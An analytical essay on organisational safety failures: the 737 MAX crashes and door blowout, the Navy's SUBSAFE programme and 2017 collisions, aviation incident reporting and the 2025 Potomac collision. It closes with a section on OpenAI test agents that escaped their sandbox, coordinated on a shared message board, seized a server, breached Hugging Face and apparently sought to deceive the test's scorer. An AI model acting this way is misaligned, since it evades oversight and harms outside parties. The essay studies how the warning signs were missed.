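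Tempo reported that after the crash, Boeing pointed out that the crew of the 28 October flight had used the existing procedure, which seemed to confirm that pilots could handle the fault. Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, however, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why that crew had handled the fault and the next had not, and why Lion Air had not repaired it.

The third pilot's presence is much of the answer to Cox's question. Most flights carry only two pilots, so the landing in Jakarta is weak evidence that a normal crew would have found the switches in time.

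### Flying on between the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. Neither the directive nor a Boeing bulletin from the day before mentioned MCAS, although an FAA draft had. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. On 27 November, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that trained pilots were part of the system and that a software fix might take about six weeks.

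In December the FAA estimated what would happen if Boeing never fixed MCAS. Even with the directive, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It assumed that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes over 30 years assumed that MCAS would stay unfixed. The agency never intended that, so the relevant risk is for the months before July, which can be estimated roughly from the agency's numbers. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, they would accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. An average of 400 aircraft in service for seven months would accumulate 233 aircraft-years, which gives about a 2.4% chance of a crash.

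That result depends almost entirely on the assumption about pilots. If 1 false activation in 100 ends in a crash, 15 crashes imply 1,500 false activations, or between two and three in the seven months. The table holds the number of false activations constant and varies only the pilots' performance.

| Share of crews who fail to respond correctly | Chance of at least one crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|
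| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 2.4% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 70% |

The FAA's estimate of how often false activations would occur seems to have been about right. The fleet grew from roughly 240 aircraft to 387 between the two crashes, and at that rate it would have had about one false activation in that time. At least one occurred, on the Ethiopian flight. A single event can't confirm the estimate, but it suggests the error was mainly in the assumption about pilots.

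By December the FAA had reasons to doubt that assumption. Of the two crews it knew had faced a false activation, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance that at least one of two would crash was about 2%. The FAA could still reasonably expect later crews to do better, because two flights are a tiny sample, crews who coped easily might have left no record, and neither crew had seen the directive, but it had no test showing how much better. On 17 December Boeing told the agency that before certification it had run no simulator tests of the combination of failures that could falsely trigger MCAS.

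Stephen Dickson, the FAA's administrator, explained the decision by telling the committee in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. In later written answers, he acknowledged that it had known of the faulty sensor and MCAS's response, and that it had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision by saying that the design relied on pilots to intervene. He also said he did not know the details of the 15-crash estimate.

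The directive was a reasonable first response in early November, when the investigation had barely begun. Relying on it after mid-December is much harder to defend. The FAA did not know about Boeing's ten-second test, but it could have asked for a simulator trial in which ordinary crews faced a false activation with all the warnings on. That would have taken far less time than the software fix. Boeing had the stronger reason to ask for a grounding, because it knew both the test result and the gaps in its analysis. Instead, in January 2019 it told the FAA that MCAS did not affect flight safety and proposed that pilots only be required to read about the system.

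In February an FAA draft review concluded that Boeing had complied with the rules on MCAS. Compliance was a poor guide to safety, as it had been with the leakage limit at Davis-Besse. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that six days after the date of that draft, agency officials described the Lion Air crash to him as a "one-off".

After the Ethiopian crash, China, Britain, France and others grounded the MAX. On 12 March the FAA said that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". It grounded the aircraft the next day, after Boeing showed that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part in the Ethiopian wreckage was in a position that allowed MCAS to operate. For those three days the FAA required evidence that the aircraft should be grounded, whereas the foreign regulators acted on the resemblance between the crashes while the investigation was just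 starting.

Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it uses both sensors and does not activate repeatedly. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. The recommendation followed simulator tests in which pilots had not used the right emergency procedures, according to a New York Times report cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing could have run similar tests before it sold the aircraft.

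### The door panel of January 2024

On 5 January 2024, six minutes after an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 took off from Portland, Oregon, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of the fuselage. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, according to CBS News. Parts of the seat beside the hole also flew out, but it was empty (AirlineRatings, *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout*, 2025), so the blowout was a near-miss partly through luck.

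Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the panel during a repair and never put them back. Any one of them could have held the panel in place, investigators told Michigan Public (2025), but they could not determine who had closed it. Only certain technicians were supposed to open or close such panels, and none of them was working at the time. Nobody properly recorded the job, so no inspector checked it, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

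The final report of July 2025 gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide its factory workers with adequate training, guidance and oversight. The crashes stemmed from engineers' flawed judgement in the MCAS analysis, whereas the door panel came loose because factory workers skipped steps in the written procedures. The factory failure is closer to what Pierson had warned about in 2018, though the stated cause does not include schedule pressure.

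The FAA had missed warnings here too. The NTSB found that the agency did not deal effectively with known problems in Boeing's record-keeping despite repeated signs of them, Airport Industry-News reports. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. Either could have checked the factory's repair records against the aircraft for missing entries before a panel came off.

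OPB (2025) reported that Homendy credited Kelly Ortberg, who became Boeing's chief executive in the summer of 2024, with many safety improvements, but told the National Transportation Safety Board's June 2025 meeting that the company needed to do more. Board members wanted everyone at Boeing to understand its safety plan as well as the executives did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Their concern was reasonable, because the plan would not prevent errors such as closing a panel without its bolts unless mechanics understood it too.

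The NTSB also urged the FAA to assess Boeing's safety culture and to focus its audits and inspections on past and systemic problems. The FAA replied that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversaw the company and would keep up aggressive oversight until Boeing fixed its production quality. Many of the recommendations repeated ones the Transportation Department's inspector general had made in 2024, and the FAA was still working on them 17 months after the accident.

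## Submarine certification and aviation incident reporting as safeguards

The investigators of the Columbia accident cited SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as a model for NASA. Civil aviation has had a confidential system for reporting near-misses since 1976. Yet two of the Navy's surface ships had fatal collisions in the summer of 2017, and an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025 after years of recorded close encounters.

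### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a congressional committee, describes the most likely sequence of events. Sullivan was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, so he knew the programme well but also had reason to present it favourably.

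Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. They found 14% of the tested joints substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Compressed air should then have forced the water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

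One bad joint in seven was a strong reason to test the other 2,855. Doing so would have kept Thresher in the yard.

### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. A manual and a set of diagrams show which parts fall within SUBSAFE's boundary, so a shipyard worker can check whether the rules apply to a particular valve.

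For work inside the boundary, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, which includes weld forms, test results and the signature of the person who did the job. Without these records the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the work was. Those who want to sail must therefore prove that the submarine is safe. On the eve of the Challenger launch, by contrast, those who wanted to stop were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

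Certification continues after delivery. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair must document the work and restore the system to its certified condition. The Navy also schedules inspections of critical equipment throughout a submarine's life and tracks them so that none is missed.

Three separate offices take part in certification:

- The technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow an exception.
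- The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and has to show that the submarine meets the standards.
- The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work.

Each of them can stop the process until someone resolves its concern. U.S. Navy briefing slides call this "separation of powers". Exceptions exist, but a programme manager with a deadline cannot grant one to himself, whereas Mulloy could waive the shuttle's launch constraint himself.

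The separation is incomplete because all three offices belong to the same command. For a new submarine, the final signature comes from the executive in charge of submarine programmes. He must first confirm that the others agree and discuss any dissent.

Several approvals also add little protection if they all rest on the same evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss one dangerous fault in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one fault in 125. But if they all miss the same faults because they trust the same false weld records, they will still miss one in five. SUBSAFE's auditors reduce this danger by inspecting a sample of the installed equipment as well as the paperwork. They also examine how shipyards, contractors and Navy headquarters work between certifications.

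Every year the Navy teaches its submarine workforce about the loss of Thresher. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying during the collapse. The training keeps the loss vivid for those who joined long afterwards, which NASA had struggled to do once the veterans of Challenger left.

Even so, the programme weakened. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation. Over the next few years, audits and equipment failures raised doubts about the quality of the work. Senior reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success" and a tendency to treat standards as goals. The Navy did not make the safety office independent until September 1985, more than two decades after founding SUBSAFE. The reviews are perhaps the best evidence for the programme's design, because the Navy detected the decline and responded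 without first losing a certified submarine.

### Submarine losses before and after 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. From then until Sullivan's testimony in 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. According to Orzalli, a retired admiral who once chaired the programme's oversight committee, the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

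Luck can't explain a change this large. It is harder to know how far the risk would have fallen without SUBSAFE. A simple calculation that assumes losses happen independently at a steady rate shows how much the answer matters.

| Loss rate without SUBSAFE | Expected losses in 40 years | Chance of one loss or none |
|---|---|---|
| One every 3 years (the 1915–63 average) | 13.3 | About 1 in 40,000 |
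| One every 6 years | 6.7 | 1% |
| One every 12 years | 3.3 | 15% |

The risk was probably falling anyway. The average includes the primitive submarines of 1915, and designers and crews had learned a great deal by 1963. After Thresher sank, the Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, which would have reduced the danger even without any physical changes to them. Separate programmes for reactors, fire and weapons may have prevented other losses. Sullivan's totals also don't adjust for how many submarines the Navy had or how much time they spent at sea.

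Scorpion also does not provide a useful comparison between certified and uncertified submarines. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If so, its loss is little evidence of whether the programme works, and some of the 16 earlier losses may also have had causes outside SUBSAFE's scope.

SUBSAFE has probably saved submarines, because it controls the faults that most likely sank Thresher, such as bad joints and a weak system for surfacing. The number saved can't be determined from the total losses.

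### The Navy's surface fleet in 2017

Crews of the Navy's surface ships also need certifications, in areas such as seamanship and air warfare. According to GAO, 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, a more than fivefold increase since May 2015. *New evidence of dismal readiness among Navy's Japan-based ships* (Navy Times, 2017) reported that over two-thirds of the lapsed certifications had been out of date for at least five months. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired seamanship certifications.

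GAO had warned in 2015 that these ships had no dedicated training periods in their schedules. Crews trained while under way or in the short gaps between voyages. The Navy planned new schedules but had not introduced them by September 2017. TMJ4's *Concerns raised over safety of US Navy's Pacific Fleet* reported that the operational schedule was the most common reason for an expired certification. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) reported from a congressional hearing that maintenance waivers were also increasing.

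The fleet had two further warnings that year. Defense Daily reported that USS Antietam ran aground in January and that USS Lake Champlain collided with a South Korean fishing vessel in May, killing no one. Seven sailors died in June when USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, and ten more died when USS John S. McCain collided with a merchant ship near Singapore. The Navy began a fleet-wide investigation only after that fourth accident, according to gCaptain's *Over a Third of U.S. Navy Ships in Pacific Lack Training Certification*.

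The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reported that Fitzgerald's crew lacked all ten warfare certifications and McCain's lacked six, and that the Navy objected to these findings. The lapses alone are weak evidence of what caused the collisions, because most destroyers and cruisers in Japan had lapsed certifications and did not collide. Events on board are stronger evidence. McCain's watchstanders did not know the ship's steering and propulsion systems well enough, according to Marine Link. Watch teams had also let other vessels pass much closer than the distance at which they were supposed to call the captain, without working out those vessels' course or speed.

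The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) examined all four accidents and found that risks had accumulated "insidiously" until people could no longer recognise them (quoted in Military Times, *Navy finds deep-rooted failures led to fatal collisions*, 2017). According to a U.S. Navy summary, pressure to meet operational demands had led commanders to "rationalize declining standards". This is normalisation of deviance, though the evidence of danger was a growing list of expired certificates rather than damaged hardware.

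A submarine with missing weld records can't be certified, but the Navy could give a destroyer with an untrained crew a training waiver, called a Risk Assessment Mitigation Plan. The reviewers recommended cancelling all of these waivers and checking the readiness of each ship based in Japan, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Navy Releases Fleetwide Readiness Review*. Fleet headquarters and ship commanders had let training decline while trying to keep ships at sea, so the people responsible for the standard were also under pressure to relax it.

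Crews are harder to certify than pipes because seamanship fades without practice, which takes time away from operations, while a good weld lasts for years with occasional inspection. SUBSAFE does not cover navigation, so it would not stop a submarine from hitting a ship.

### Two crews and one Virginia mountain

Aviation's reporting system began with a near-miss whose lesson did not reach enough people. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was at 7,000 feet, 44 miles from Dulles airport near Washington, when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving an altitude, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. The crew saw 1,800 feet on their chart and immediately descended to that altitude, which was safe only closer to the airport. Flight Safety Foundation reports that the aircraft struck Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

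The NTSB held the pilots primarily responsible for the crash but also blamed unclear air traffic control procedures, according to FAA's *Boeing 727-231*. Six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says the other airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing such details to other companies.

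A shared warning about the near-miss might well have saved flight 514. Pilots needed the information, and so did the FAA, which could have changed the procedure. But the accident report, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, states that both TWA and the Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misinterpret the words "cleared for the approach".

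### Confidential reports to NASA

The FAA responded by asking NASA to design and run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on 15 April 1976. Pilots were unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so the FAA pays for the system but the reports go to NASA, which neither enforces the rules nor investigates accidents.

Anyone involved in aviation can report an incident, however minor, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A safety analyst reads the report and removes anything that could identify the sender. Analysts then combine accounts of the same event, classify them and add reports to a searchable public database. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports in enforcement actions, but the FAA can still act on a violation it discovers independently, even if the pilot reported it.

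NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than 2.3 million reports. If a report suggests a serious hazard, NASA alerts an organisation with authority over the hazard. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. Alerts are sent for "evaluation and possible corrective actions", so ASRS can tell the FAA that an approach is dangerous but has no power to close the approach itself.

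NASA credits the reports with helping to shape several improvements, including the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Railways, healthcare and firefighting have adopted similar systems, which shows that people in those fields found the idea valuable, but this is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents.

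### The 2025 collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was following the Potomac River past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport while an American Airlines regional jet circled to land on runway 33. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people aboard.

According to the NTSB's accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying along the river's east bank at its route's 200-foot limit would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to runway 33. Safety depended mainly on visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye. Before the collision, the helicopter's instructor told the controller that he had the jet in sight, but the crew had probably not identified it. When the controller told them to pass behind the jet, a transmission from the helicopter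 blocked the crucial words.

Several organisations had recorded close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport.

| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | Same period | 85 |
| Pilots' reports through airline safety programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 |
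| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 |
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 |

The 15,214 encounters were not all near-misses, because a pilot who can see another aircraft half a mile away may be in no danger. The 85 closest passes allow a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose that the aircraft collide if they come within 75 feet sideways and 25 feet vertically, and that close passes spread evenly across the larger range of 1,500 by 200 feet. Then one close pass in 160 would be a collision:

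(1,500 ÷ 75) × (200 ÷ 25) = 20 × 8 = 160

At 85 passes in 39 months, that means about one collision every six years. The real risk was probably lower, because pilots who notice each other late can still steer away. But even a tenth of the estimated rate, one collision every 60 years at a single airport, would have been a strong reason to move a helicopter route.

Some of the figures were reassuring but misleading. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets too close. Near Washington it issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which ranked the airport 114th of 257. But designers had disabled these instructions below 900 feet to prevent false alarms, so the system could not give one during the last part of the approach to runway 33.

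An automated FAA tool that searched radar data for dangerous encounters flagged 874 events around the airport from June 2022 to May 2025. FAA reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers focused on whether people had followed the rules. Regulators had also relied on compliance at Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group that proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled that senior managers never explained why they did not adopt it. The group also asked the FAA to mark dangerous places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots", but the FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

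An FAA order required officials to review the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could produce no record of a review for Washington. On 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts, which it could presumably have done at any time in the previous twelve years.

The airport added to the pressure by accepting more arrivals than the tower could comfortably handle, and controllers described a "make it work" mindset. They sent some jets to runway 33 to gain space between landings, and relied on pilots to avoid helicopters by eye. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they assigned one controller to both the helicopter and airliner positions. One controller was handling both on the night of the collision.

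Investigators searched these records knowing where the collision had happened, and a similar search might find worrying encounters at other airports. The NTSB acknowledged that airports are difficult to compare without a standard measure of "too close". But the controllers had identified this route from the 2013 near-miss, before the collision.

### Whether people report without fear

In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment but still answer for reckless conduct. Evidence from the Potomac investigation suggests that such a policy helps only if people also notice hazards and expect someone to act on their reports.

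Controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, and they or their colleagues filed 520 voluntary reports about the airport between January 2011 and August 2023. Elsewhere in the FAA's air traffic organisation, some staff feared retaliation. One safety specialist would speak to investigators only after she retired, and described several events that staff were required to report but did not. After the accident, the FAA reassigned the tower's managers, which the NTSB thought inconsistent with a positive safety culture. The reassignment could be justified if the managers had performed badly, but staff elsewhere may still have taken it as a warning.

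Investigators found little fear of punishment in the Army helicopter unit, yet its brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. A promise not to punish pilots addresses only one of the reasons they fail to report. Research cited by the NTSB found that pilots often don't report because they fear the consequences, but also because of the effort involved or because they doubt that anything will change.

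Many of the Army's pilots may also have seen nothing to report. Most of the pilots whom investigators interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below the route's altitude limit kept them clear of airliners. On the stretch where the collision happened, 49% of flights in a 13-month sample went above the limit at least once. The Army did not monitor flight data, and nobody routinely told helicopter crews when they had triggered an alert in an airliner. When one helicopter operator learned of its part in such alerts, it changed its procedures.

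These findings come from interviews in a single investigation, so they can't show how much a just-culture policy would improve reporting in general.

### Giving a safeguard enough power

ASRS passed warnings from one airline to another, but the controllers in Washington had already told the FAA about the danger, and nobody there had to either accept their proposal or justify refusing it. An effective rule would require a named official to answer each serious warning by a set date and give reasons in writing. Someone outside the unit would also have to check that the answers arrived, because the FAA already had a duty to review its helicopter routes and apparently neglected it.

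The NTSB recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in one. These measures would make a hazard harder to overlook, but they would not give anyone the power to close a route while officials argue about the hazard.

The power to halt a submarine is most useful to someone who does not have to meet the schedule. The ultrasonic tests on Thresher had to fit around the vessel's departure, and the surface fleet's training had to fit around its operations. Under SUBSAFE, the submarine waits until the offices agree. This veto is probably tolerable because SUBSAFE's scope is narrow. If a safety office could halt a submarine over any defect, including a faulty galley oven, commanders would soon look for ways around it.

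Independence also depends on who controls the safety staff's pay, promotion and time. A safety officer has less real authority to stop a project if her bonus or next job depends on its manager. The offices that certify submarines are separate from one another, and NASA shields ASRS from the FAA's enforcement staff even though the FAA funds it. In the Army's Washington aviation brigade, until shortly before the collision, one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could spend only half his time on flight safety. The helicopter battalion's own safety officer was also a pilot, and about three-quarters of his safety work was on ground safety and occupational health.

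Even SUBSAFE is vulnerable to staff shortages. Sullivan told Congress that the command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998, but that departures had left a net gain of only 300. With further mandatory cuts under way, he was concerned that the command would soon have too few staff to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly.

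## OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. AI agents are models that can act through software, for example by running code or using websites. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get past the isolation in late May. In June they investigated an alert and let the test continue. In July they found a more serious breach, repaired it and restarted testing within two days.

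Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Its technical report gives the sequence of events, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises it for the public. OpenAI published both on 26 August.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of difficult problems that OpenAI uses to measure models' hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its products, because they would have hidden the models' full ability. The isolated environment, or sandbox, was meant to keep the agents off the internet. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI later released, played a smaller part.

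### Who knew what, from May to July

| Date (2026) | What had happened | Who at OpenAI knew | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training tried to reach the internet and failed | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | None |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet and left each other messages on a shared server | An internal team saw instances of both | None that OpenAI has disclosed |
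| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call responders, who traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | They advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the server | Responders, and leaders who were unaware of the message board | Took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the server and closed the routes they knew about | The same people | Hacking tests resumed |
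| 11–13 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Nobody | None |
| 19–20 July | An alert led staff to the agents' activity, then to the link with Hugging Face | Responders, then company leaders | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

### A failed attempt, then a breach

On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get internet access, but the sandbox stopped it.

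Someone reading the log that day could have felt reassured, like the depot manager whose operator caught the overfilling tank. A more cautious reader would have noticed that an agent with no legitimate way to finish a task had attacked the barrier instead. OpenAI runs so many agents that even a strong barrier would eventually fail. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Near-miss bias does not explain the lack of response on 8 May, because there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI read the log at the time.

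By late May, an internal OpenAI team had seen the sandbox fail. Even without knowing what would happen in July, the team could have concluded that the network restrictions did not work and that agents meant to work alone were communicating. The failure may have looked like an oddity because nobody outside OpenAI had reported any harm. OpenAI has not disclosed what the team thought or whom it told.

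The best-supported explanation is that the information did not reach people with enough authority. OpenAI says that on 5 July neither the message board nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent" to the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents. That wording could mean that nobody had told them, or that someone had and they missed the point.

Delay was also more dangerous than in most of the industrial cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Unlike a corroded pipe, which only gets weaker if nobody repairs it, a model rewarded for one exploit can learn to look for others. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

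### The alert of 27 June

The responders who handled the June alert correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They also worked out that agents were using the shared server both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but they advised letting the run continue.

The decision to let the run continue is the hardest to defend given what people knew at the time. The isolation had clearly failed, and OpenAI would have lost little useful data by stopping. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can find and exploit a weakness by itself, and a run in which agents help each other does not measure that. Agents had also taken administrator control of the server the day before. If the responders had halted the run and inspected the server, they might have discovered the takeover eight days earlier.

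Near-miss bias is a plausible explanation. Hacking is expected during a hacking test, so the responders may have felt that they had dealt with the scanning once they knew where it came from.

The run may also have continued because it was unclear who had the authority to stop it. OpenAI reports that on-call staff "advised" that there was no need to stop, but does not name anyone who made the decision. After the incident, it promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests that the old rules were vague, although companies also rewrite clear rules that people ignored.

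The explanations call for different remedies. If responders had the power to stop the run but saw no danger, they would need better training in what these signs mean. Training would not have helped if they saw the danger but thought the decision was someone else's.

### Two days from discovery to restart

On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage on the server. Responders investigating the outage the next day found that agents controlled the server. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, blocked the known routes and told the software's manufacturer about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

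This was a competent repair of a specific fault, but it did not address the agents' tendency to look for faults. Replacing the missing relay at Davis-Besse in 1977 was the same kind of repair. OpenAI's timeline shows that agents tried and failed three times to reach outside addresses on 6 July, within 12 hours of the rebuilt server coming online. Just after midnight on 8 July, an attempt succeeded, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

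A leader who knew about the first message board could have concluded that agents were teaching each other, and that many of them would look for another route if one was closed. OpenAI's explanation that its leaders did not know about the board is therefore important, but not very reassuring. On-call staff in the incident-response organisation had known about it since 27 June, yet this did not influence the decision to restart.

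Schedule pressure is the remaining possible explanation, but neither OpenAI's report nor the press coverage of it shows that such pressure was behind any of these decisions. People in a hurry might have restarted after two days, but so might people who sincerely believed they had fixed the problem. Documents like those from Davis-Besse on the cost of an early shutdown would be evidence of haste, but nobody has published anything comparable about OpenAI.

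### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and flags dangerous plans, but it was not running this monitor on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what behaviour to look for. An earlier alert would have prevented the intrusion only if someone had acted on it, and the people who received the June alert did not stop the run.

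The decisive alert came on 19 July and concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Stolen credentials found on 20 July matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced, which revealed the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face had meanwhile found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation, so it might well have identified the source even if OpenAI had not.

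### Hindsight, new behaviour and missing reasons

OpenAI gives several reasons for its slow response. It concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. The public summary from the same day uses "should", which comes closer to admitting a mistake.

It is fair to say that the failed attempt of 8 May stands out only in hindsight, because an investigator who knows what happened in July can easily pick it out of an immense number of training records. That argument is weaker for late May and 27 June, because staff did not need to know about July to see that supposedly isolated agents were online and communicating. Knowing how many similar alerts the responders had handled that spring, and how many had proved harmless, would also help in judging them fairly, but OpenAI has not published those numbers.

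OpenAI also points out that the agents' behaviour was new and did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This may explain why a security responder failed to see a scanning alert as evidence about what the model was trying to do. But by the end of June the behaviour was no longer new to the company, because an OpenAI team had seen it a month earlier.

The third part of the explanation is that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for testing. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the models posed much less danger to customers than they did in the test. It is also a reason to monitor tests more closely than products, but OpenAI monitored them less closely.

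OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The impossible tasks were foreseeable, since ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of its problems might have no solution. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also had at least a record of an agent responding badly to an impossible task on 8 May.

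Critics of the report object that it leaves out the reasoning of OpenAI's own staff, which is its most serious gap for anyone studying the organisation. The Rogers Commission questioned Mulloy and Boisjoly about what they had believed on the night before Challenger's launch. Nobody has published similar testimony from the team that saw the breach in May, the people who responded on 27 June or those who approved the restart.

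OpenAI remains the only source for the decisions of May, June and 5 July, because the outside review, though valuable independent evidence about the agents, did not cover them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

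Legal investigations may uncover more. According to The Next Web, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had already told it to preserve documents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models, but only once a model is on the market, so the requirement may not cover the research model that did most of the damage.

### A warning OpenAI acted on

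OpenAI acted on at least one warning sign in 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained to work on a task for a long time, staff saw failures that existing tests had not detected. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

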